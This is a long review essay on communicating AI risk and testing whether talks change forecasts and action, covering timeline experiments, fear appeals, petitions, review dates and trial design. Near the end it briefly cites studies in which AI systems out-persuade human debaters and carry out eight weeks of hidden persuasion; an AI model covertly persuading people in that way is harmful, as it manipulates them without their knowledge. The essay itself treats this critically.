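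Researchers can't schedule an incident or randomly assign people to hear about one, but they can ask a panel the same questions every month, so that they already have "before" answers when the next major release or warning comes. They can then compare people who heard about it with people who didn't, and check three months later whether any change has lasted. Because people who follow the news differ from those who don't in other ways, researchers should compare how much each group's answers changed, not just their final answers.

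## Moving from concern to priority and action

The local officials who became more worried about AI after ChatGPT's release also became more supportive of regulating it. In experiments, however, people who read a warning often rate the danger a little higher but want the same policies as before and do nothing new. Some of this is reasonable. A woman with a sick parent and a mortgage can become more worried about AI and still have more urgent things to do. But people also fail to act because they doubt the forecast or can't see what they could usefully do, and a speaker can address both.

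### Transformative AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether 2,440 US adults would find a danger two years away more pressing than one 36 years away. They published the results in the Journal of Politics in 2025. Three randomly chosen groups read that, according to experts, advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers ranging from software engineers to nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group received no timeline.

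Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated how worried they were. They also gave their views on policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that three messages with different timelines together raised concern about losing jobs to technology. However, shorter timelines generally didn't raise concern more than longer ones, and the messages didn't change policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that participants who read a forecast expected automation only slightly sooner. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

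When the researchers analyzed each date separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. They suggest that people may have found it more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. This is plausible, but a significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 don't prove that the later date worked better. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two dates. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for nearer dates, but not a small one.

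### Disbelief, inattention or views about government

Disbelief probably explains much of the result. If reading about 2026 barely changed when people expected jobs to disappear, the experiment could hardly test whether expecting earlier job losses changes policy views. Participants who doubted the 2026 forecast were right, since AI had no large effect on employment by late 2026. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. Asking would help distinguish people who rejected the date from people who accepted it but wanted the same policies anyway.

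Inattention may have weakened the effects too. In the three-country experiment by Battiston and colleagues, participants answered questions about the political statement they had read. When the researchers left out people who made several mistakes, the statements' effects roughly doubled. Careful readers may also differ from other people in other ways, so attention may not fully explain the increase. But a small effect on policy views could be hard to detect in a sample where many people skim.

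People who agree about a threat can still disagree about what governments should do. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians by Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez, found that seeing AI as a threat predicted support for policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. So a worried worker may reject retraining because she would rather keep her job. This can't be the full explanation, because Menon and Zhang's messages didn't raise support for limiting automation either. Distrust of government could reduce support for all these policies, which researchers could check by measuring trust before participants read a forecast.

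Another, simpler reason is that a forecast about AI doesn't show whether a basic income would work. Someone who opposes it because she thinks it discourages work has no reason to change her mind when she learns that AI may arrive in 2030.

### From an opinion to a signature

Battiston and colleagues came closer to measuring action. In October and November 2024, their 11,418 participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician, or no statement. They then said whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. At the end of the survey, they could follow a link to sign. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

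| Statement | Wanted politicians to act | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +0.8 points (could be chance) |

The figures are differences from the control group, in which 64% wanted politicians to act and 45% were willing to sign a petition asking them to. The pessimistic statement convinced some people that politicians should act, but didn't make people noticeably more willing to sign. The paper's title says that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, but only the optimistic and balanced statements clearly reduced it.

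Most people who said they would sign also didn't do so. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said yes. Part of the gap may be due to the survey's design, because the polling company didn't allow the link to appear next to the question and participants had to answer more questions first. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match the signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment can't show whether any statement changed how many people signed.

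The effects on policy views didn't last, either. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to act or in which policies they preferred. The smaller sample made small differences harder to detect, and a US election and the collapse of the German government had happened between the surveys. Still, the support a speaker measures right after a talk may be gone within a few months.

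Politicians had not made AI a priority either, although most voters in the three countries wanted intervention. AI and automation did not feature prominently in the main parties' programmes or their leaders' Facebook posts. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties hesitate because nobody knows who will gain or lose from AI in the long run.

Voters may also hold back because they expect governments to deal with the problem without their help. Todd Rogers and his co-authors argue that people tend to believe others will come to share their views, and suggest that this belief could explain why people skip political rallies and why officials postpone difficult decisions. Someone who is sure that governments will regulate AI once it becomes dangerous has little reason to sign anything now. A speaker could ask her what she expects governments to do, by when, and what would make them do it.

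### Making a distant danger feel near

Menon and Zhang based their experiment on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. If so, reducing psychological distance should make a danger feel more concrete and more worth acting on. Researchers have tested this mostly on climate change. Surveys consistently find that people who feel further from its consequences are less willing to act, but experiments that try to change how distant the consequences feel have mixed results, according to *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation*. The survey findings may arise partly because people who already act pay more attention to nearby consequences.

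In the largest experiment, making climate change feel closer (reducing its "psychological distance") changed beliefs slightly but didn't increase effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance raised belief in climate change the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Making people feel negative emotions increased their willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%.

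To measure effort, the researchers let participants do a dull task, searching through numbers for particular combinations. Each page a participant completed, up to eight, paid for planting a real tree. None of the 11 interventions increased the number of trees, and the three that did best on the other measures all appeared to reduce it.

The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. The reduction therefore doesn't show that feeling closer to climate change makes people less willing to act. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, five other interventions appeared to increase tree planting, though some of the negative effects remained. Belief also had little room to rise, because the average participant started at about 86 out of 100. Still, the results are a good reason not to use a change in belief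 as a measure of action.

Making a risk feel closer worked better when the message also made a small, local request. In *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, Nobel and Hiscox (2025) worked with an Australian bank to email 12,985 homeowners in wildfire-prone areas before the 2023 summer. Half the emails, chosen at random, named the homeowner's suburb. Of the homeowners who received these, 0.96% clicked a link to learn how to protect their homes, compared with 0.48% of those who received a general message.

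Doubling the rate meant that 62 people clicked instead of 31, or about one extra click for every 200 emails. The study didn't measure whether the people who clicked went on to clear leaves from their gutters. But adding a suburb's name costs almost nothing, so it may be worthwhile even if only a few of those people go on to protect their homes.

AI risk is harder to make feel local than wildfire risk, because a wildfire burns a particular place and the harm from an AI that escapes human control may not be tied to one. A speaker can name the listener's hospital or school when the risk is that staff there will rely on a faulty system, but she would have to invent most of the details to describe how a superintelligent machine would reach that hospital.

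### Fear and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by emphasising the harm they will suffer if they don't follow its advice. The extended parallel process model, proposed by the communication researcher Kim Witte, is an influential theory of when such messages work. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains, the response depends on how serious people think the threat is and whether they think they can do something about it. The second judgement depends on whether they think the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they think they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

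When people see a serious threat and an effective action against it, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If they see no effective action, they try to control their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, reject the message or tell themselves the danger is exaggerated. A listener who leaves an AI talk frightened and then refuses to read about AI may be trying to control fear in this way.

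The evidence supports a weaker version of the theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. On average, fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Messages worked better when they told people that they could act and that acting would help. But contrary to the strongest version of the theory, messages without this information didn't backfire.

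Fear appeals also worked better for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccine, than for repeated ones, such as exercising. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for several predictions about messages that mention death, including that such messages work less well when the advice threatens people's self-esteem. This further weakens the argument that extinction messages fail because people turn away from reminders of death.

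Researchers still disagree about how useful fear is. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who say fear appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. The average of 0.29 also combines what people thought, what they intended and what they did. Of the 54 articles reviewed in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one had measured behaviour. It found that adding a fear appeal to a tetanus flipchart made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

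Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the 2015 analysis, notes that many of the studies compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, rather than frightened people with calm ones. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she advises against relying on fear alone and says teaching people the skills they need will probably work better in most situations.

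The main difficulty in applying this research to AI is that most people have no quick way to protect themselves from an AI that escapes control. A vaccine takes a few minutes and protects the person who gets it. Lessons about COVID-19's growth increased support for distancing in 2020, when people could start distancing that day. Climate campaigners face a problem closer to that of AI campaigners. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) notes that even concerned people may do nothing because they think their actions don't matter. People who do act often choose recycling over more effective steps, such as flying less.

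Sinclair and colleagues tested 17 interventions on 7,624 US adults, including one in which people chose an action, planned the steps and anticipated obstacles. They report that some interventions motivated action without harmful side effects. But the main outcomes were ratings and intentions, and the petition experiment shows that few intentions may turn into action.

A speaker should suggest a one-time action suited to the audience and be honest about how much it would achieve. A hospital manager could ask her board to decide which medical decisions software may make without a doctor's approval. A legislator's assistant could arrange a briefing on the AI bills before Congress. A retired teacher could write to her representative, though the speaker shouldn't pretend that one letter is likely to change the law. It is hard to justify frightening people further if the speaker can't name anything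 worthwhile for them to do.

### Preparing for disasters and adding up the years

People often underprepare even when effective precautions exist. In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther attribute this to six biases: focusing on the short term, forgetting past disasters, optimism, inertia, considering only some of the relevant facts, and copying other people. Someone with these biases may know that her house could flood and still not buy insurance, because the premium is due today, the last flood was 20 years ago and none of her neighbours has a policy.

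One remedy is to describe the risk over a longer period. A 1% yearly chance of a flood is easy to treat as zero. Over 25 years in the same house, the chance of at least one flood is about 22%, which is harder to ignore.

The same calculation works for any constant yearly risk. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 2% a year. The chance of avoiding it for one year is 98%, and if the yearly risks are independent, the chance of avoiding it for 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 33%. Adding 2% twenty times gives 40%, which is too high because it counts futures with more than one disaster more than once.

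Treating each year's risk as independent is reasonable for floods but doubtful for AI, because the risk in every year may depend on one fact that nobody knows yet, such as how hard it is to control very capable AI. The table compares three invented cases, each with a 2% risk in the first year.

| What the yearly risk depends on | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
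| Equal chances that it is 4% or zero | 9% | 17% | 28% |
| A 10% chance that it is 20%, otherwise zero | 7% | 9% | 10% |

In the last case, the total can never exceed 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the danger doesn't exist. Each safe year is also evidence that it doesn't. A speaker who multiplies a yearly figure over decades should explain why she expects the risk to stay the same. She should also give the yearly figure, because quoting only the longest period can easily make any risk look alarming.

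### False alarms, fatigue and fatalism

A precaution can be worth taking even if the disaster probably won't happen. If it costs $10,000 and would prevent a loss of $500,000, it saves money on average whenever the chance of the loss is above 2%. But if each warning signals a 2% chance, 49 of every 50 will, on average, be followed by no loss, and a person who has seen 30 warnings pass that way may reasonably wonder whether to listen to the next.

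Stating probabilities and dates helps people tell a wrong warning from one that correctly called an event unlikely. A speaker who said in 2024 that AI would replace most workers by 2026 was wrong, but one who gave it a 5% chance might not have been. Listeners may remember only the date, so the second speaker should repeat the probability when that date passes, especially before giving a new one.

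Fatigue can also keep people from acting on their concern. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* describes living in two worlds, an ordinary one with plenty of time and one in which AI will transform everything within a few years. The writer can bear the second for "minutes to hours" before returning to the first. This is one person's experience, but it suggests why a listener can sincerely agree with a talk in the evening and plan her next ten years as usual in the morning.

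Fatalism can also lead people to make bad decisions about their own lives. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay from about June 2025 on the forum LessWrong, reports anecdotally that some people say they don't need to save for retirement because they won't live that long. Even someone who sees a 30% chance of catastrophe before she retires has a 70% chance of needing the money. A commenter on the essay adds that believing the world will end can become an excuse to avoid smaller problems that are unpleasant but solvable.

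The essay argues that people worried about AI have spent two decades trying to frighten others into action in much the same way. The author writes that fear makes sense in a burning house, but not in one sinking into quicksand over decades, because nobody can stay in a state of emergency for that long. People burn out if their efforts also seem to achieve nothing, and terrified people may start to think that the ends justify the means. The author relies on personal observations rather than data, and speculates that some of the alarm comes from childhood trauma. That theory would be hard to test, but the argument about exhaustion doesn't depend on it.

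### Naming a date for reconsidering

As a safeguard, the essay proposes that people pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels "basically like it does today". It compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. Investors place these orders in advance because they may find reasons to hold on once the price falls, and people frightened about AI may likewise find reasons to stay frightened.

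The most important objection commenters raised to *Consider chilling out in 2028* was that 2028 is too early to test what most worried people believe. One commenter said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so roughly 80% of recorded predictions would be consistent with nothing dramatic happening by 2028. The essay's author hadn't known this, and one commenter later thought the author had dropped the proposal.

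How much a quiet year should change someone's mind depends on what she predicted. Suppose two people give these probabilities for when AI will surpass humans at every task, and it hasn't happened by January 2028:

| | By end of 2027 | 2028–2040 | Later or never | Later or never, after a quiet 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Ben | 15% | 60% | 25% | 29% |

Anna should change her plans, but Ben has learned very little. Each needs a review date based on their own forecast. The most dramatic dates get the most attention, so someone who heard only about *AI 2027* may need an earlier review date than the forecasters she thinks she is following.

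Another objection was that preventing harmful technology will matter as much in 2028 as it does now. That is true, but timing still affects whether someone should work all weekend or start a ten-year research project. A third commenter thought people should relax more now and work harder as the danger gets closer, the reverse of the essay's plan. This would reduce burnout, but it relies on people recognising when the danger is close, and some precautions, such as new laws, take years to prepare. Others asked why anyone should wait until 2028 to stop being miserable, since people can work on a serious problem without feeling terrified all the time.

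The essay's test is also too vague to settle an argument. By late 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open maths problems, yet most people's daily lives had changed little, so two people could disagree about whether things still felt the same. A better plan includes a few specific measurements and allows for more alarm as well as less. Ben could write that in January 2028 he will check METR's time horizon, the success rate of AI agents on real work and whether AI companies can reliably control their newest models. If progress has stalled, he will go back to the career he put on hold. If it has sped up and the companies' control has not improved, he will spend more time on the problem. He could give a copy to a friend who disagrees with him about AI and ask her to bring it to dinner that January.

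## Testing whether an intervention worked

To find out whether a talk improved people's forecasts, someone has to compare people who heard it with similar people who did not. A person who checks her own forecast in January 2028 will learn only whether it was accurate. Suppose a charity wants to run such a comparison for a 30-minute online lesson about AI trends. It faces much the same choices as someone testing an article, a video or a debate, and readers can judge other people's trials by how they handled those choices.

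### An outcome for each step

People can improve at one of the four steps without improving at the others, so the charity needs at least one measure for each.

| Step | What to measure | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting | Where a trend leads if it continues | A smaller error |
| Accepting | The chance of a named event within six months | A better Brier score |
| Judging | The chance of a named harm if AI reaches a stated ability | No correct answer yet |
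| Acting | How people use real money or time | Action that fits their own estimates |

Nobody knows the correct chance that very capable AI will cause a catastrophe, so neither a higher nor a lower answer at the judging step is evidence that the lesson worked. The charity can only report the change and check whether each person's answers are consistent.

The charity should also choose one main outcome before collecting any data, and publish that choice. If the lesson does nothing and the charity tests ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one "effect".

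Asking people the same questions before and after the lesson can reveal changes that don't show up in the average. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews economics experiments that give some people information and measure what changes. It points out that people who start too high and people who start too low should move in opposite directions. Suppose a good forecast is 16 hours, but half the participants say 4 and half say 40. If the lesson moves them to 10 and 34, everyone is closer to 16, but the average is still 22.

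Asking twice may also distort the answers, because people may guess what the researcher is looking for or stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Haaland and colleagues cite evidence that this bias is small, but *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that a leading study behind this view included only six experiments, all with experienced survey-takers who were easy to recruit. The charity can check for this bias by asking only a random half of its participants beforehand.

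### An equally engaging control

Half an hour of thinking about AI might make people more concerned, regardless of the lesson's content. The charity can test for this with an active control group, which receives different material instead of nothing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, while other participants talked with a human or an AI trying to change their minds.

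The control group determines what the trial can measure. If the control group takes an equally lively lesson on the history of aviation, the trial measures the whole effect of a lesson about AI. If the same teacher instead explains how chatbots work, it measures what the trends add. A control group that gets no lesson can still help the charity decide whether to offer one, but the result won't show which part of the lesson mattered. If both groups get a lesson, they should rate how interesting it was, because a good teacher will almost always have more effect than a dull leaflet, whatever the topic.

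A speaker can randomly assign people who sign up for a live event to one of two rooms. She should repeat this on several evenings, because a heckler or a broken projector affects everyone in the room.

### Forecasts that resolve within months

The charity can score participants on short-term forecasts, since it can't wait until 2040 to see whether their long-term ones were right. For example, it can ask them how likely it is that METR will publish a time horizon above a stated length by June, or that US unemployment will pass a stated level, and calculate Brier scores once the outcomes are known.

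Haaland and colleagues find that paying participants for accurate answers often reduces partisan bias on political questions but makes little difference on other subjects. Payments can also lead people to look up the answers. In one experiment, people answered less truthfully when researchers explained the full payment formula. Haaland and colleagues therefore recommend telling participants that honest answers are in their interest, and giving the formula to anyone who asks.

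A more serious weakness of short-term forecasts is that everyone forecasts the same six months. If AI advances unusually fast in that period, a lesson that merely raised every forecast will look very effective. Adding more questions about AI's abilities won't solve this, because one surprise can shift all the answers in the same direction, as it did for the benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. Questions about employment and economic growth help, because people who expect fast technical progress can easily overestimate those.

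### A follow-up weeks later

Most effects shrink after the lesson ends. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) reports 18 survey experiments in which people answered the same questions again about ten days later. Coppock measured persistence by dividing the later effect by the first one, so a lesson that raised scores by 0.20 standard deviations at first and 0.08 later would have a persistence of 40%. The ratio is unreliable when the first effect is close to zero.

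Other researchers have followed up with participants after conversations with a persuasive AI (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025), messages about climate change (*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*), and conversations meant to make people more aware that they might be wrong (*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, 2026). Haaland and colleagues also describe experiments on economic forecasts.

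| What people received | Time until follow-up | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Various arguments, facts and framings | 10 days | About 50% |
| A professional forecast of a recession | 2 weeks | 41% |
| Past growth in house prices | 2 months | 72% |
| A political conversation with an AI | 1 month | 36–42% |
| One message about climate change | 1 week | 32% |
| Three messages about climate change | 1 week | 83% |
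| A reflective conversation with an AI | 2 weeks | About 100% |

Coppock found that the effects of new information last longer than those of framing, which changes only what people emphasise. That is encouraging for a lesson that teaches people to count doublings, but a single follow-up after a week would still be too early to show whether its effects last. After eight weeks, three climate messages no longer had an advantage over one, and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded. The petition experiment's effects on policy views had also disappeared after about two months. Follow-ups at one and eight weeks would show how much people keep at first and how much lasts.

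The later surveys should use trends that participants haven't already seen. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested in three countries whether help with fact-checking made people better at telling true claims from false ones. After a week, no kind of help had a clear benefit. An apparent benefit in the American results arose only because people were seeing some of the same claims again.

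The charity should also report how many people drop out of each group. If the lesson bores sceptics and they don't return, the remaining participants will look more convinced than the full group was.

### A measure of behaviour

Information usually changes beliefs more than behaviour. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues describe, accurate figures on incomes made Americans 12 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had grown, but left their policy preferences largely unchanged.

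Actual donations are a better test than stated intentions. Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to Save the Children and found that AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers. The charity running the test could give each participant $5 to keep or donate to either a group that wants stricter AI laws or one that wants looser ones. Offering both groups makes the researchers seem less partisan. It also lets the charity check whether donations track people's estimates of the danger, because people whose estimate fell should give less to the group that wants stricter laws than people whose estimate rose.

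Survey results may also fail to carry over into ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation with an AI moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers then tested eight weeks of hidden persuasion about universal basic income. They estimated that it would change votes on a basic income proposal by one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

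### Are participants trying to please?

Demand effects seem to be small in online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. Knowing this did not change the results. Some participants could also earn 25 cents by confirming the hypothesis, but even this changed the results in only some experiments.

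Participants may not have been paying attention. Many failed to pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) attributes this explanation to a researcher named Sood. If he is right, the finding is little reassurance for someone surveying an attentive live audience. Mummolo and Peterson also note that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues in face-to-face contact, which are absent from online surveys but common in lecture halls.

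Researchers can estimate how large experimenter demand effects could be by telling one group that they expect high answers and another that they expect low ones. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) did this for 11 common tasks and estimated limits averaging 0.13 standard deviations. That is modest, but many effects in research on AI messages are also modest. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. One option is a follow-up that looks like an unrelated survey, with a different invitation and several questions on other subjects.

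### The flattening-trend test

The most useful addition to the trial is a trend that is leveling off. If the charity shows people only fast-growing trends, it can't tell whether the lesson taught them to extrapolate or just to give higher numbers.

Misinformation researchers have faced the same problem. A game that teaches people to reject all headlines will look successful if players are tested only on false ones. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend showing both true and false items and measuring discernment, the difference in how much people believe the two. Researchers should then check whether any change in discernment came from the true items, the false items or both.

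To test how people extrapolate trends, the charity could ask them to forecast two series three years ahead without saying what the series measure. One runs 2, 4, 8, 16 and will reach 128 if it keeps doubling each year. The other runs 8, 12, 14, 15 and will reach about 16 if its yearly gains keep halving. The table gives invented average forecasts for a control group and for people taught each of three lessons.

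| Group | Growing series (correct: 128) | Flattening series (correct: 16) | First forecast ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Lesson A | 90 | 17 | 5.3 |
| Lesson B | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Lesson C | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |

Only Lesson A's students raised their forecasts for the growing series and lowered them for the flattening one, as people who had learned to read a trend would. Lesson B's students did best on the growing series, but they also doubled their forecasts for the flattening one, which suggests that they had learned alarm or optimism. Lesson C taught general doubt. Using both series also helps with demand effects, because a participant who gives high numbers to please the researcher will get the flattening series wrong.

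If the charity scores the test by subtracting one forecast from the other, the control group gets 30 and Lesson B gets 60, but only because Lesson B's forecasts are all doubled. Dividing one forecast by the other avoids this. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes a similar problem with ratings of news. In its model, people who mostly use the two ends of a seven-point scale get a difference score more than twice as large as people who use the whole scale, although both groups are equally good at telling true news from false.

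A ratio isn't enough either, because forecasts of 212 and 40 would both be too high but still give the same 5.3 as Lesson A. The charity therefore also has to check the error on each series. It should decide beforehand whether overestimating a flattening trend is as bad as underestimating a growing one.

The test is fair only if two conditions hold. First, the slowdown must be visible in the data, since nobody can spot an S-curve that has barely begun to bend. Second, the control group's forecasts for the flattening series must be too high, as forecasts of slowing trends were in Harvey and Reimers's experiments. If they are too low, a good lesson should raise them. Researchers can check both conditions in a small pilot. Using several series of each kind also reduces the effect of any one unusual series on the result.

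Research on *Bad News*, an online game that teaches players the tricks behind misinformation, shows how much this kind of test can matter. *Good News about Bad News* reported a randomised trial in which the game changed reliability ratings by 0.60 standard deviations. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, then reanalysed five studies of this game and a similar one. Players had become more inclined to call both true and fake news false, but no better at telling them apart. *Re-examining the bad news game* reached a similar conclusion with Indian headlines.

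*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that such games and videos do improve discernment, without making people more sceptical of everything. Although Sander van der Linden co-wrote both this paper and the first study of *Bad News*, the meta-analysis rests on far more data than the 2023 reanalysis. Researchers can settle the dispute only with experiments that include true headlines.

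### How many people, and what a null result rules out

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With two equal groups, 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial needs about 15.7 / d² people in each group, where d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 |
| 0.20 | 392 |
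| 0.16 | 613 |
| 0.08 | 2,450 |

The AI timelines experiment described by UC Merced had 2,440 participants, or 610 in each of four equal groups, which matches the row for a detectable difference of 0.16. Comparing all three groups that read a timeline, combined, with the control group lowers the detectable difference to about 0.13.

Suppose the charity also has 610 people per group and finds a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The margin of error is about 0.11, so the true effect probably lies between −0.09 and 0.13. The result rules out an effect of 0.2, but not one of 0.1. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the lesson could still have raised the average by three points. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on what the lesson costs, so the charity should decide on the smallest effect it cares about before it starts. A null result is also weak evidence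 about the lesson's content if participants didn't take it in, which a few factual questions at the end can check.

Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 people per group, or 1,000 if 30% are likely to miss the follow-up. Even that may be too few to measure how much an effect fades. If an effect of 0.16 standard deviations halves by the follow-up, detecting the remaining effect requires 2,450 people per group at follow-up, which means starting with 3,500 if 30% drop out. Rare actions are also hard to study. If 3% of the control group sign a petition, a trial with 610 people per group can reliably detect an increase only if the lesson more than doubles that share.

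Asking people questions before the intervention allows a smaller trial. If their first answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the first answers roughly halves the number of people needed. Without that adjustment, a speaker with 100 listeners split between two rooms can detect only differences above about 0.56 standard deviations. She would do better to pool her results with those of other speakers who give the same talk.

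### Signs of a misleading result

A reader can spot many weak studies without checking any statistics:

- The audience chose to come. People who give up an evening for a talk on extinction may respond differently from people who would never attend one.
- There is no control group, so news, repeated questions or a wish to please the speaker could explain the change.
- Only agreement ratings changed. Someone can agree more strongly that AI is a serious issue without changing a single forecast.
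- Confidence rose, but nobody measured accuracy. At the Harvard event, the share of people who were very or completely confident in their risk estimates rose from 17% to 28%, which Kestin and Soares considered consistent with real learning. A persuasive talk for a false conclusion could have the same effect.

### Persuading people towards a contested view

Teaching people to calculate a doubling time raises few ethical problems, but persuading them that AI may kill everyone raises more because well-informed people disagree about the risk. AI researchers who answered one version of a question about this risk in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16%, so some must have given far higher numbers than most. A speaker who presents only the highest or lowest estimates misleads the audience, even if everything she says is true.

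Listeners can't tell from the force of a campaign whether it is right. Advocates who believe AI endangers lives may feel that the stakes justify whatever persuades, but so may people who believe that panic about AI will deprive the world of new medicines. A speaker can also persuade by supplying claims faster than a listener can check them, which has nothing to do with being right. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, AI beat elite debaters even though the debaters had picked the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. It averaged 294 words per reply to their 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received coaching disappeared.

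A speaker can ask of any technique whether she would be comfortable explaining to the audience how it works, and whether it would work less well if her conclusion were false. A graph with the full record and a stated range passes both tests. A frightening story with no probability attached fails the second, and the hidden persuasion in the eight-week experiment would fail the first if a campaign used it.

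She should also disclose her interests, including her employer, her funding, any shares in AI companies and any book she is selling. Haaland and colleagues describe research in which households allowed for the bias they saw in official inflation figures, so listeners can adjust for a speaker's interests if they know them. She might say, "I work for a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws, and my estimate of the risk is higher than most researchers' estimates." This disclosure may make the talk less persuasive. The charity could measure that effect by including the statement for a random half of participants.

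Somebody other than the teacher should analyse the trial's data, and the charity should commit to publishing the result whatever it is. If it plans a disguised follow-up, it should get participants' permission at the start to send them other surveys, and should explain the connection afterwards. When the forecasts resolve, it should send everyone their scores and, if the lesson worked, offer it to the control group.
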